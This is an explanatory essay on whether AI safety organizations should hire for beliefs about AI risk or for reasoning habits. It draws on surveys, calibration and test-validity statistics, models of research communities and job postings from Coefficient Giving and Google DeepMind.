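# Hiring for AI Safety: Screening for How People Reason or for What They Believe About AI Risk

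## What an employer can screen for: beliefs, reasoning habits and seriousness

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field work on safety teams at AI companies and in nonprofit research groups, government institutes and policy organizations. They test AI models for dangerous abilities, study how to make AI systems behave as people intend (the problem of alignment), look for ways to contain systems that do not, and advise governments.

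AI safety organizations can choose staff partly for what applicants believe about the dangers of AI. Conclusion screening selects candidates for agreeing with particular claims about AI risk, such as that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Disposition screening selects candidates for how they form, state and revise beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. No known study has compared the two inside these organizations, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from hiring documents, psychological tests, forecasting tournaments and experiments on how people judge one another's reasoning.

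The choice matters in practice because qualified people are scarce. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes proposals for outside auditors to check AI companies' safety practices. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. METR, an organization that AI companies already bring in voluntarily to test their models, does similar work, but Irwin reported that too few people have the skills to staff such a demanding regime. Any further hiring requirement, including one about beliefs, makes the pool smaller.

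### What people in the field disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts it at effectively zero. Most researchers surveyed give estimates much nearer the low end. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures.

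People who seek the subject out tend to be more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a similar question before it began and found a mean of 50.5%. The comparison is rough, because the surveys differed in wording and answer format and were more than two years apart. Still, applicants to AI safety organizations select themselves in much the same way, so an employer who never asks about beliefs may well end up with a pool that leans towards concern.

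People also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Two groups of writers with opposed views set out their differences in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. The other group, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expect slower change, thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

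A third disagreement is over threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, such as takeover by a misaligned system or misuse by someone who wants to make a weapon. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments of optimistic and pessimistic speakers and found concern about human misuse on both sides. Several optimists held that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilization starts with the people who use them. Several pessimists feared that a few states or companies would use AI to control whole populations.

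Two careful people who share a threat model can still look like members of opposing camps, because moderate differences at each step of the argument compound. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes a four-premise argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Its premises include the claims that competing actors will build very powerful AI because they cannot coordinate to hold back, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is so hard, and that misaligned AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% per premise, it gets about 6%.

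People who reason carefully can still disagree about AI risk because the evidence does not yet settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, found too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of current systems would develop into a risk of losing control of AI.

### Four things to test, and four candidates

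An employer can screen for beliefs about AI risk by asking candidates how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen. The answers are quick to get and easy to compare.

A person can know the arguments about AI risk well and still reject them. Field measured familiarity and belief separately in a survey of 111 AI experts. Respondents rated their knowledge of terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of that term or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, so an employer who tests vocabulary will probably favor believers without meaning to. Field's data don't show whether reading the arguments persuades people or whether worried people read more. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers,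 and most of them came through one fellowship program.

A reasoning disposition is a habit of thinking that a person shows across many subjects. Psychologists have named several. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise the view when the evidence warrants it. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Both habits should help guard against myside bias, which is judging evidence and arguments more favorably when they support one's own view. Interviewers can have this bias as easily as candidates.

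Seriousness about safety is a readiness to give possible harms weight in one's work and conduct, even when one thinks them unlikely. Field's survey of experts offers good evidence that people can take AI risks seriously while thinking them exaggerated. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. A survey answer is weak evidence of conduct, though, and an employer would learn more from what a candidate did the last time a safety check threatened a deadline.

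Four invented applicants for a job testing AI models show how these qualities combine.

- The calibrated believer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%, can name findings that would lower the figure, and has a good record on past predictions.
- The dogmatic believer says 95% and reads every new result as confirmation. The high number is not itself the fault; the trouble is that no result could bring it down.
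- The calibrated doubter says 3% and has as good a record as the calibrated believer. This applicant would run every safety test in full, on the grounds that a 3% chance of disaster on that scale is plenty.
- The indifferent doubter also says 3% and reasons well about most things, but regards the tests as paperwork and would skip them if nobody checked.

All four know the standard arguments, the indifferent doubter thanks to a week of reading before the interview. If the employer could measure each quality perfectly, the results would be these:

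| What the employer tests | Calibrated believer | Dogmatic believer | Calibrated doubter | Indifferent doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion (catastrophe is a substantial risk) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Familiarity with the arguments | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reasoning disposition | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Seriousness about safety | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disposition and seriousness together | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

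The calibrated doubter fails only the test of conclusions. The indifferent doubter passes the test of disposition, because someone can reason well without being serious, so an employer who stops asking about beliefs has to look at seriousness separately. Real applicants can also give the answers an employer seems to want instead of accurate ones, so the indifferent doubter can pass as a believer just by saying "40%".

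### A real case of seriousness without the usual conclusion

There are real examples of such doubters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL and placed its outlook on a chart with two axes. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organizations, that stand between a capable technology and its effects.

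People who see only AI's potential expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics. An opposing group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants the technology to fit them. STABL's founders take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, which they think few people do.

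Kapoor and Narayanan have said in advance that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself, would count against their view. Many forecasts of explosive progress rest on it. They do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think better technical design cannot overcome the outside obstacles to building and deploying very powerful systems. But they had written earlier, in a passage that Asterisk reprinted, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. They are still testing AI agents on open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

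Their practical advice is also cautious. In *Asterisk* they agreed with the *AI 2027* team that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate frontier systems, and that governments should strengthen whistleblower protections. This shows that people can reject a central forecast of the field and still support much of its precautionary program. Their advice doesn't prove that they are calibrated, which would take a record of predictions.

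An employer screening for conclusions would pass such a candidate if it asked whether misaligned AI is a real hazard, but fail them if it asked whether automated AI research will probably end in superintelligence.

Testing for seriousness has a similar weakness. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected that the "normal technology" view sets aside a category of "speculative" risks and discourages preparing for dangers that are not immediate enough. An interviewer who shared that objection might score Kapoor or Narayanan low on seriousness for holding that view, and the employer would then be screening for what candidates believe.

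### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone gives many separate claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them should turn out true. If only half do, the person is overconfident. Some employers use the word more loosely to mean being clear about uncertainty, but a candidate can be very clear about uncertainty and still be badly calibrated.

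Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so the believer and the doubter can both be calibrated even though one says 40% and the other 3%. Each has a good record on other questions, and the question on which they differ has no answer yet. A person can also be calibrated without knowing much. On a quiz where half the statements are true, someone who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells the employer nothing about which statements are true. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scoring rules that also reward forecasters for distinguishing what will happen from what will not. Researchers call people with unusually accurate records in these tournaments superforecasters.

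An employer who judged calibration on a test as short as 20 questions would mistake a fair amount of luck for good or bad calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person gives each of 20 independent claims a 70% chance, 14 should come true on average, but the count will fall outside the range from 12 to 16 about one time in five.

### Reliability, validity and what a correlation buys

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person across occasions, items or raters. If two interviewers watch the same conversation and one scores the candidate's open-mindedness at 9 out of 10 and the other at 4, the score depends heavily on who gave it.

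Validity is how well a measure tracks what it is meant to measure or predict. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, two interviewers may agree closely about a candidate's open-mindedness because the candidate charmed them both or agreed with them both. But low reliability does limit validity. In standard test theory, the correlation between a measure and a trait cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.5 cannot correlate above about 0.71 with anything.

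Researchers usually report validity as a correlation, where 0 means the score has no linear relationship to the trait and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. To interpret a value in between, suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by test score. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), those people average about 1.75 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean score. Their expected advantage on the trait, in standard deviations, is 1.75 times the correlation.

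| Correlation between test and trait | Average advantage of those hired, in standard deviations | Where that average falls among all applicants | Share of those hired who are below the applicant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th percentile | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 70th percentile | about 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 81st percentile | about 16% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 96th percentile | 0% |

A test that has a correlation of 0.3 with a trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in that trait, but it is still useful to an employer with many applicants. It raises the average hire from the middle of the pool to about the 70th percentile. It is much less useful for judging one person, because nearly three in ten of those hired would have less of the trait than the average applicant, and some of those turned away would have a great deal of it. The gain also shrinks when the employer hires a larger share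 of applicants. Hiring the top half at the same correlation gives an average advantage of only about 0.24 standard deviations.

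## The arguments for and against screening by conclusion

Even a reliable and valid test is useful to an employer only if it measures something that matters to the job. Defenders of conclusion screening think that beliefs about AI risk do matter, because they affect the work in ways that talent and good character can't make up for. Much of this debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety staff and donors belong to it. People in the movement call a candidate who shares its goals "value-aligned", a term unrelated to aligning AI systems.

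### Shared premises save time

Ben Pace's dialogue *Field-Building and Deep Models* has two invented characters argue about how the AI safety field should grow. Albert wants it to grow quickly and worries that people hire others like themselves. Ben wants slow growth because he thinks a team has to share "deep models", detailed working pictures of the problem. He compares such a team to a startup whose founders have thought about a new idea for so long that they are ten or more steps of reasoning away from everyone else. They make thousands of decisions based on that reasoning, so he thinks every cofounder needs to share at least 90% of it.

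Albert objects that an office manager or a web designer doesn't need to share anyone's feelings about the fate of humanity. Ben isn't so sure, because a web designer has to know the organization's goals well enough to picture the typical visitor, and an operations manager has to decide whether a workshop should spend more on food or on travel.

But these examples only require staff to understand the premises. A designer can know who visits the site and why, and still think the visitors worry too much. Ben also gives the example of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In its early hiring, it cared about how easily people could say how strongly they held their beliefs and what caused them, a reasoning habit that both believers and doubters can have. Ben also reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, particularly wanted colleagues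 who understood their models, still disagreed, and worked from a new perspective.

Understanding an argument without agreeing with it saves only some of the time spent debating it. A colleague who rejects the third step may raise it again whenever a decision rests on it. People can agree to work on an assumption they doubt, as engineers build to a specification they would not have chosen, but this gets harder the more of the plan they reject. In the comments on the dialogue, a defender of Ben's view compared the field to a startup accelerator. A startup might need to get twenty steps right to succeed, ten common to all startups and ten specific to its product. The accelerator wants every founder to get the common ten right and wants variety in the rest. But in alignment research, people disagree about which steps belong to the common ten.

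### Motivation under pressure

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds something odd in a model a week before its release, and everyone else wants to ship it. A tester who thinks catastrophe is likely has a reason to hold out that doesn't depend on the manager's approval. Animal charities have had a similar debate about hiring. *Talent, value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, by someone with over 20 years' experience in staff development and related work, argues that people who care deeply about a mission are often more willing to challenge bad decisions. On this view, they treat the mission as a limit on what they may do.

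It doesn't follow that the tester needs a high estimate of the risk. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and a small probability of an enormous harm can justify a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A safety test costs $1 million and, if the catastrophe is otherwise going to happen, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. The expected saving is then the probability of catastrophe times $1 billion:

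- At 40%, the figure given by the calibrated believer among the four invented applicants, the test saves an expected $400 million.
- At the calibrated doubter's 3%, it saves $30 million, which is still thirty times its cost.
- The test stops being worth its cost only when the probability falls below 0.1%.

Both applicants should therefore run the test. They would disagree about a measure that had the same effect but cost $100 million, because it pays for itself only if the probability is above 10%. The believer would adopt it, and the doubter, though just as serious, would refuse. Beliefs about probability therefore matter more for someone who decides whether to delay a product by a year than for someone who runs the tests. Even then, the employer should want the decision that follows from the more accurate estimate, which may be the doubter's.

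The argument does require a minimum probability, though a low one. Someone who puts the chance at effectively zero, as Yann LeCun does, would have no reason of this kind to run the test. A common objection to expected-harm reasoning is that it can make even a one-in-a-billion chance look urgent if the imagined loss is large enough. People can reasonably refuse to act on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate, but 3% is not that small, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that in any given year.

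A better objection is that the doubter may accept the arithmetic and still skip a test to meet a deadline, because skipping one test will almost certainly do no harm. But the believer faces nearly the same temptation. In the example, skipping the test leads to a catastrophe it would have prevented about once in 33,000 times if the doubter is right, and once in 2,500 times if the believer is right. Either way, the test will probably never matter, and a high estimate of the overall risk doesn't guarantee that the tester will take care over it anyway.

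### Research that managers can't check

An employer who can measure results can pay for them without caring much about why people produce them, but safety research is often harder to judge. A researcher decides which odd findings to follow up and which to leave out of the report, and the manager may never learn what the alternatives were. Those choices depend on how the researcher understands the problem. Someone who thinks it far-fetched that an AI system would deceive its developers may treat a suspicious result as a software bug and move on.

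This is probably the best argument for asking about beliefs, and the animal-charity post also singles out leadership and hard-to-monitor work as where hiring for shared values matters most. But believers can make the opposite mistake and see deception in a software bug. A researcher's threat model also guides their attention more than their overall probability does. Two people who both say 30% may be looking for quite different dangers, so an employer who asks only for the number won't learn which dangers each has in mind.

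There is a little evidence on a related question, whether organizations do better with insiders who share their outlook or with outside experts. In a discussion of *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, one commenter had wanted Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, to hire more outside experts. To support the case, the commenter listed all the charity's known major problems and noted whether outsiders had helped. Outsiders had done better about as often as worse. A second commenter had tried the same exercise and got similarly mixed results.

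The tally was informal and made by people close to the events. Another commenter pointed out that if the outsiders arrived only after insiders had created the problem, the outsiders' record would show little about what they could have done earlier. The tally therefore isn't evidence for either policy, though it is evidence against the idea that outsiders reliably do worse.

### What people do after they leave

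A job in AI safety gives people skills, contacts and a respected name on their CV, all of which they can take elsewhere. Several researchers left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to found a company that aims to automate work. An employer might hope that people who fear AI would be less likely to use what they learned to speed up AI development.

Screening for belief in AI risk offers weak protection against hiring people who will go on to build advanced AI. People who thought advanced AI was very dangerous helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping to develop it more safely than others would. Someone who reasons well may also change their mind after joining, so the belief an employer hired them for may not last as long as their reasoning skills.

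It also matters what candidates would do if they were rejected. A committed believer would probably look for another safety job. A doubter with a background in ordinary machine learning might go back to making AI systems more capable, so hiring the doubter could add more to the total amount of safety work. That gain shrinks if the doubter leaves after a year with better skills and no more interest in safety than before, so employers have a reason to consider seriousness when hiring.

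### How hiring for agreement hides mistakes

In an invented example, ten equally able applicants put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. Their median estimate is 6.5%. An organization that hires only applicants who say 10% or more gets the last four, whose median is 25%.

The hiring rule raises the staff's median estimate from 6.5% to 25% without any new evidence about AI. For evidence to move one person's estimate that far, it would have to be nearly five times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not. New employees will meet four able people who all put the risk at 10% or higher, but not the six equally able people who gave lower numbers, and may take this as a sign that informed people are worried.

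If an employer hires only people who accept a claim, their agreement is not evidence for it, because the new staff would all accept it whether it was true or false. The employer also turns away the people most likely to spot a mistake in the shared view. If the true risk is 3%, staff hired for believing it is much higher may still work that out, but they start a long way off and hear little at work that would lower their estimates.

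An organization can try to make up for this by looking outside itself. One reader of Pace's dialogue proposed that a field needs plenty of variety among its organizations but little within each, so that each explores its own approach in depth while the field covers many. This would answer much of the objection if different organizations hired for different beliefs and took one another's findings seriously. It would fail if they all applied the same rule, because the six rejected applicants in the example would find no job in the field, and outsiders would see a profession that agreed the risk was at least 10%.

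### Agreement as a sign of good reasoning

An employer might value a candidate's agreement about AI risk mainly as a sign of clear thinking. If the arguments for AI risk are good, people who reason well should tend to accept them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly agreement indicates good reasoning.

Take 100 invented applicants, of whom 30 reason well. Suppose 60% of the good reasoners agree with the employer's claim about AI risk, against 40% of the others. Then 18 good reasoners agree, and so do 28 of the others. The probability that an agreeing applicant reasons well is

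(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39.

That is somewhat better than the 0.30 the employer would get by picking applicants at random. But most of those who pass are still not good reasoners, and the employer has turned away 12 of the 30 good reasoners who applied.

The result depends on the claim. The table holds the share of good reasoners at 30% and varies how many people in each group agree with the claim.

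| Good reasoners who agree | Others who agree | Chance that an agreeing applicant reasons well | Chance that a disagreeing applicant reasons well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

When nearly all good reasoners accept a claim and 40% of the others do, an applicant who agrees may still be only as likely as not to be a good reasoner. Disagreement is strong evidence of poor reasoning, however, because hardly any good reasoners disagree. An employer could therefore justify rejecting people who deny something that careful thought makes plain. To identify good reasoners with confidence, it would need a claim that most other applicants get wrong, which would work more like an exam question with a known answer. A claim that almost everyone accepts, such as that AI systems sometimes behave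 in ways their developers did not intend, is nearly useless for this purpose.

The size of the risk from AI doesn't seem to have a settled answer that an employer could test candidates on. Superforecasters have disagreed with AI specialists about it. And an employer that chose its staff for accepting its claim about the risk can't find out how many good reasoners accept that claim by asking them.

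### Candidates who learn the right answer

These calculations assume that applicants say what they think. If half of those who disagree pretend to agree, and good and poor reasoners do this equally often, the chance that an agreeing applicant reasons well falls from 39% to 33%. If only the poor reasoners among them pretend, at the same rate, it falls to 27%, which is lower than if the employer chose applicants at random.

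Candidates can fake the desired beliefs more easily when those beliefs form a familiar set. *What actually is "value-alignment"?* argues that when effective altruists call someone value-aligned, they usually mean that the person is committed to a particular package of views that goes well beyond wanting to do the most good. A candidate can learn such a package from blogs and podcasts. An employee who got the job by hiding doubts has a reason to keep hiding them, so the employer may never hear its own staff's objections.

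The commenter who made the Effective Ventures tally made the related point that people sometimes confuse someone who sincerely tries to do the job well with someone who professes to care about the mission but does little for it. In the commenter's view, only the first is very valuable.

Applicants can also fake their way through disposition screening. They can learn to say "I could be wrong" as easily as "I'm worried about misaligned AI". The risk of faking is a reason to prefer disposition screening only if good reasoning is harder to imitate than agreement.

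### Kitcher's model: dividing people between methods

Philosophers of science have studied whether research groups need members who disagree. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether scientists who each reason well could still form a community that does badly. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought science was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

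His simplest model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. Everyone agrees that method 1 is more promising. In one version, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities. With *N* chemists in all, the sum is greatest when the number working on method 1 is

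*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Some chemists should use method 2 whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This happens when there are many chemists, extra people help quickly, or the methods are close in promise. Suppose there are ten chemists, with invented values of *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.3. They succeed 57% of the time if all ten use the better method, and 71% of the time if six use it and four use the other.

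Kitcher suggested that ambition could help divide people between the methods. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, some people will choose the less crowded method. With the same numbers, the chemists end up split eight to two between the methods and succeed 68% of the time.

All ten chemists in this model hold the same belief about which method is better. The community benefits because they work on different methods, and an employer can arrange that by assigning people to projects. So the model gives a reason not to put all the staff on the method they favor, but no direct reason to hire people who disagree. However, the model assumes that everyone working on a method is equally useful, whereas people may put little effort into a project they think is hopeless. An employer also can't assign anyone to an approach that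 nobody on the staff has thought of.

Kitcher also compared putting everyone on the likelier of two rival theories with dividing them between both. Dividing is better when *p* × *u*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁. The probabilities that the likelier theory and its rival are true are *q*₁ and *q*₂, and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. *u*₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory, and *u*₂ is the smaller value of settling the dispute by pursuing both. If *u*₂ is half of *u*₁ and the probabilities are 55% and 45%, dividing is better as long as *p* is above 20%. Once the likelier theory reaches 75%, no value of *p* is high enough. On this reasoning, variety is most valuable while a question is wide open, as the question of losing control of AI still is.

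Kitcher's model relies on the strong assumptions that everyone knows the correct probabilities and can recognize a right answer. Alignment researchers often can't recognize one, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg weakened the idealizations in earlier models of this kind and found that the results did not hold and, under some conditions, reversed.

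### Zollman's model: beliefs that decide what people test

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models, published in 2007 and 2010, in which differences of belief matter directly. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe them with an example about doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and then repeats these steps:

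1. Prescribe whichever drug seems better, 1,000 times.
2. Look at the results, along with those of any colleagues they are in touch with.
3. Revise the degree of confidence by Bayes' rule.

Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce information about it. If a run of unlucky results discourages everyone, they all return to the old drug and never discover their mistake. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor heard from only two neighbors reached the truth more often than groups in which every doctor heard from all the others, because unlucky results reached fewer doctors at once. Starting the doctors with more extreme beliefs, which are harder to shift, also helped. Combining extreme beliefs with limited communication did not help, because the disagreement then never ended. Groups in these models need transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people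 to test the alternatives and then gives way to the evidence.

In the model, a clinic that employed only doctors who preferred the old drug would never try the new one, so it could never learn that the new drug was better. A clinic that employed only believers in the new drug would keep testing it and could find out if they were wrong. The harm done by screening for conclusions therefore depends on whether the shared belief leads people to run tests that could refute it. A team that expects AI systems to deceive people will look for deception and should lower its estimate if it repeatedly finds none, while a team that thinks deception is impossible won't look. This favors hiring people who think the danger is possible, but it doesn't justify requiring them to assign it a high probability. A team whose members all expect takeover by a misaligned system may still neglect misuse.

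Zollman's result about communication is fragile. When Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with ten doctors and raised the new drug's success rate to 51%, the advantage of poorly connected groups fell below two percentage points. At 52.5% it disappeared. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the poorly connected group always reached it but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helped only where learning was hard, with few researchers, little data and options almost equally good. AI safety may well fit that description, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities match which models.

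The best-known historical example is also weaker than it was. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on acid, although bacteria turned out to be the main cause. The usual story is that the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer's 1954 study of 1,180 people single-handedly persuaded the profession to drop the bacterial explanation. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analyzed English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. The case still shows a field giving up a good hypothesis too early, but it no longer shows one widely read result misleading everyone.

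The claim that groups need some period of disagreement has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found this need in all the models they discussed, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods of improving group decisions work by prolonging disagreement. Rosenstock and colleagues preferred to do this through stricter standards of evidence, or through researchers who keep investigating both theories even when one looks less promising, rather than by hiding good data from researchers. Both believers and doubters of high AI risk would meet the need if they kept testing the opposing case.

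## What AI safety organizations say they look for

AI safety organizations decide whether people who believe in AI risk and people who doubt it work on the same staff. Their job advertisements and careers pages are the most direct public evidence of what they want. A few organizations ask applicants to agree with a claim about AI, most ask for motivation, and some ask for particular habits of reasoning.

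### Coefficient Giving: views, and readiness to change them

The clearest written request for a reasoning disposition comes from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its 2026 statement of what it expects of staff, *Operating Values*, names four values, which are ownership, openness, calibration and inclusiveness. Under openness, Coefficient Giving wants staff to accept that its basic assumptions about philanthropy or the world may be mistaken, and to judge unfamiliar arguments on their merits even when the implications are odd. Under calibration, it wants them to explain what they believe, how confident they are, their reasons, and why someone might reasonably disagree.

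Coefficient Giving says it looks for more than calibration in the technical sense, including making rough quantitative estimates, checking the reasoning behind expert conclusions, deferring to people who are better placed to judge, and knowing one's own strengths and weaknesses. This broader quality is easier to hire for because an employer can see it in a few pages of writing, while assessing calibration requires a record of predictions.

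In November 2025 Coefficient Giving closed applications for roles on its technical AI safety team, ranging from senior program associate to senior program officer. The team had three grantmakers and expected to award more than $130 million that year, or over $43 million per grantmaker. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would rely heavily on their judgment of individual grants and often of entire research agendas. A manager would find such judgments hard to check, so beliefs about AI risk matter more in this job than in most.

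Coefficient Giving asked for "well thought out views" on the sources and severity of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and on the cases for and against different lines of research. This doesn't specify a right answer, so the calibrated doubter among the four invented applicants could meet the requirement by giving good reasons for saying 3%. An excellent machine learning researcher who had never thought about catastrophic risk would not meet it. Field's survey found that familiarity and concern tend to go together, so the requirement may still bring in more believers than doubters.

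The second requirement was to update those views regularly through conversation with others. It should exclude a dogmatic believer whose estimate never moves from 95%. But it could also count against someone whose estimate hasn't changed for a year because no good reason to change it came up. And someone who shifts a little towards each new colleague's opinion would seem to meet it perfectly, though they may just be deferring or being polite. An interviewer would have to find out what changed the candidate's mind as well as how often it changed.

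Coefficient Giving planned a paid work test of six to eight hours, to be finished by mid-January and followed by interviews, and hoped to make offers in February. It didn't say which stage would test for updating. A work test can show whether someone explains uncertainty clearly, but on this schedule it can't show much about calibration in the technical sense, because few forecasts about AI research could be checked before the offers went out.

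The advertised list didn't directly require applicants to care about the risk, although the value of ownership includes putting the mission first, so the indifferent doubter might have got through on good reasoning alone. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, an advertisement for jobs on its global catastrophic risks teams that closed in May 2026, is more explicit about motivation. Applicants should have spent time engaging with catastrophic risks from AI or biotechnology and be motivated to work on them. They should also be able to find the best arguments for and against a proposition. These were different jobs, so the difference in wording doesn't show a change of policy.

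One of those teams works on projects that would be especially important if transformative AI arrived soon. Someone who thinks a later date is more likely could still do that work in good conscience, as a precaution. Coefficient Giving also said that the division has a "house view" on AI timelines and that one of the new hires might help set it, which would give that person some power to change it.

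### What changed in Coefficient Giving's values

In the 2025 version of its values, Open Philanthropy noted that it used "calibration" more broadly than the narrow technical sense. The 2026 version has no such note, so applicants who know the technical term could now expect a forecasting test. The new definition also adds adjusting to new information, bringing it closer to actively open-minded thinking.

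The advice about experts became less demanding. In 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to give much weight to a study's conclusion unless it understood the methods, and it accepted deference where staff couldn't understand the full reasoning behind a view. By 2026, Coefficient Giving still wanted staff to test experts' reasoning but accepted deference when working through a view in full wasn't worth the time. That is probably realistic for a busy grantmaker, but it gives staff an easier excuse to adopt a colleague's opinion about AI risk without examining it.

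Both versions allow dissent. In the 2025 version, employees who continued with an assignment they disagreed with were expected to say so explicitly. In 2026 they were expected to voice their concerns and then put their full effort behind the decision. This is one way to employ people who doubt a premise without repeatedly reopening the argument.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also changed its description of who can do well there. It used to want to be a place where anyone who embodied its other values could succeed. Now it wants to be one where all staff dedicated to its mission can do their best work. The new wording shifts the emphasis from reasoning habits to commitment, but the edit is small, and openness and calibration remain on the list of values.

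### Employers that ask for agreement

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team asks for something closer to a particular conclusion about AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind described the team's members as convinced that AGI might arrive soon, that its dangers are unprecedented and "potentially existential", and that they ought to act on this. It credited these shared beliefs for how much the team gets done, which is the argument from shared premises.

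The words "might" and "potentially" make the requirement fairly mild. The calibrated doubter could sincerely accept that a catastrophe is possible and that someone should work to prevent it, but a person who puts the chance at effectively zero could not. Taken literally, the post requires much the same minimum belief as the expected-harm argument. Google DeepMind added that the team disagrees significantly about the details and the best plan. However, applicants can't tell from the wording whether an interviewer would accept an estimate of 3%.

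Google DeepMind is more open than most organizations about how it judges mission alignment. It finds this hard to assess from a CV, so it encourages applicants to send a note with a paragraph on why they want to join. It asks those without relevant experience to explain why they want to move into work on extreme risks. A person reads the notes, and a short screening interview follows, designed so that heavy practice gives little advantage. The note is probably the weakest test of sincerity in this process, since applicants can learn what to write from the hiring post.

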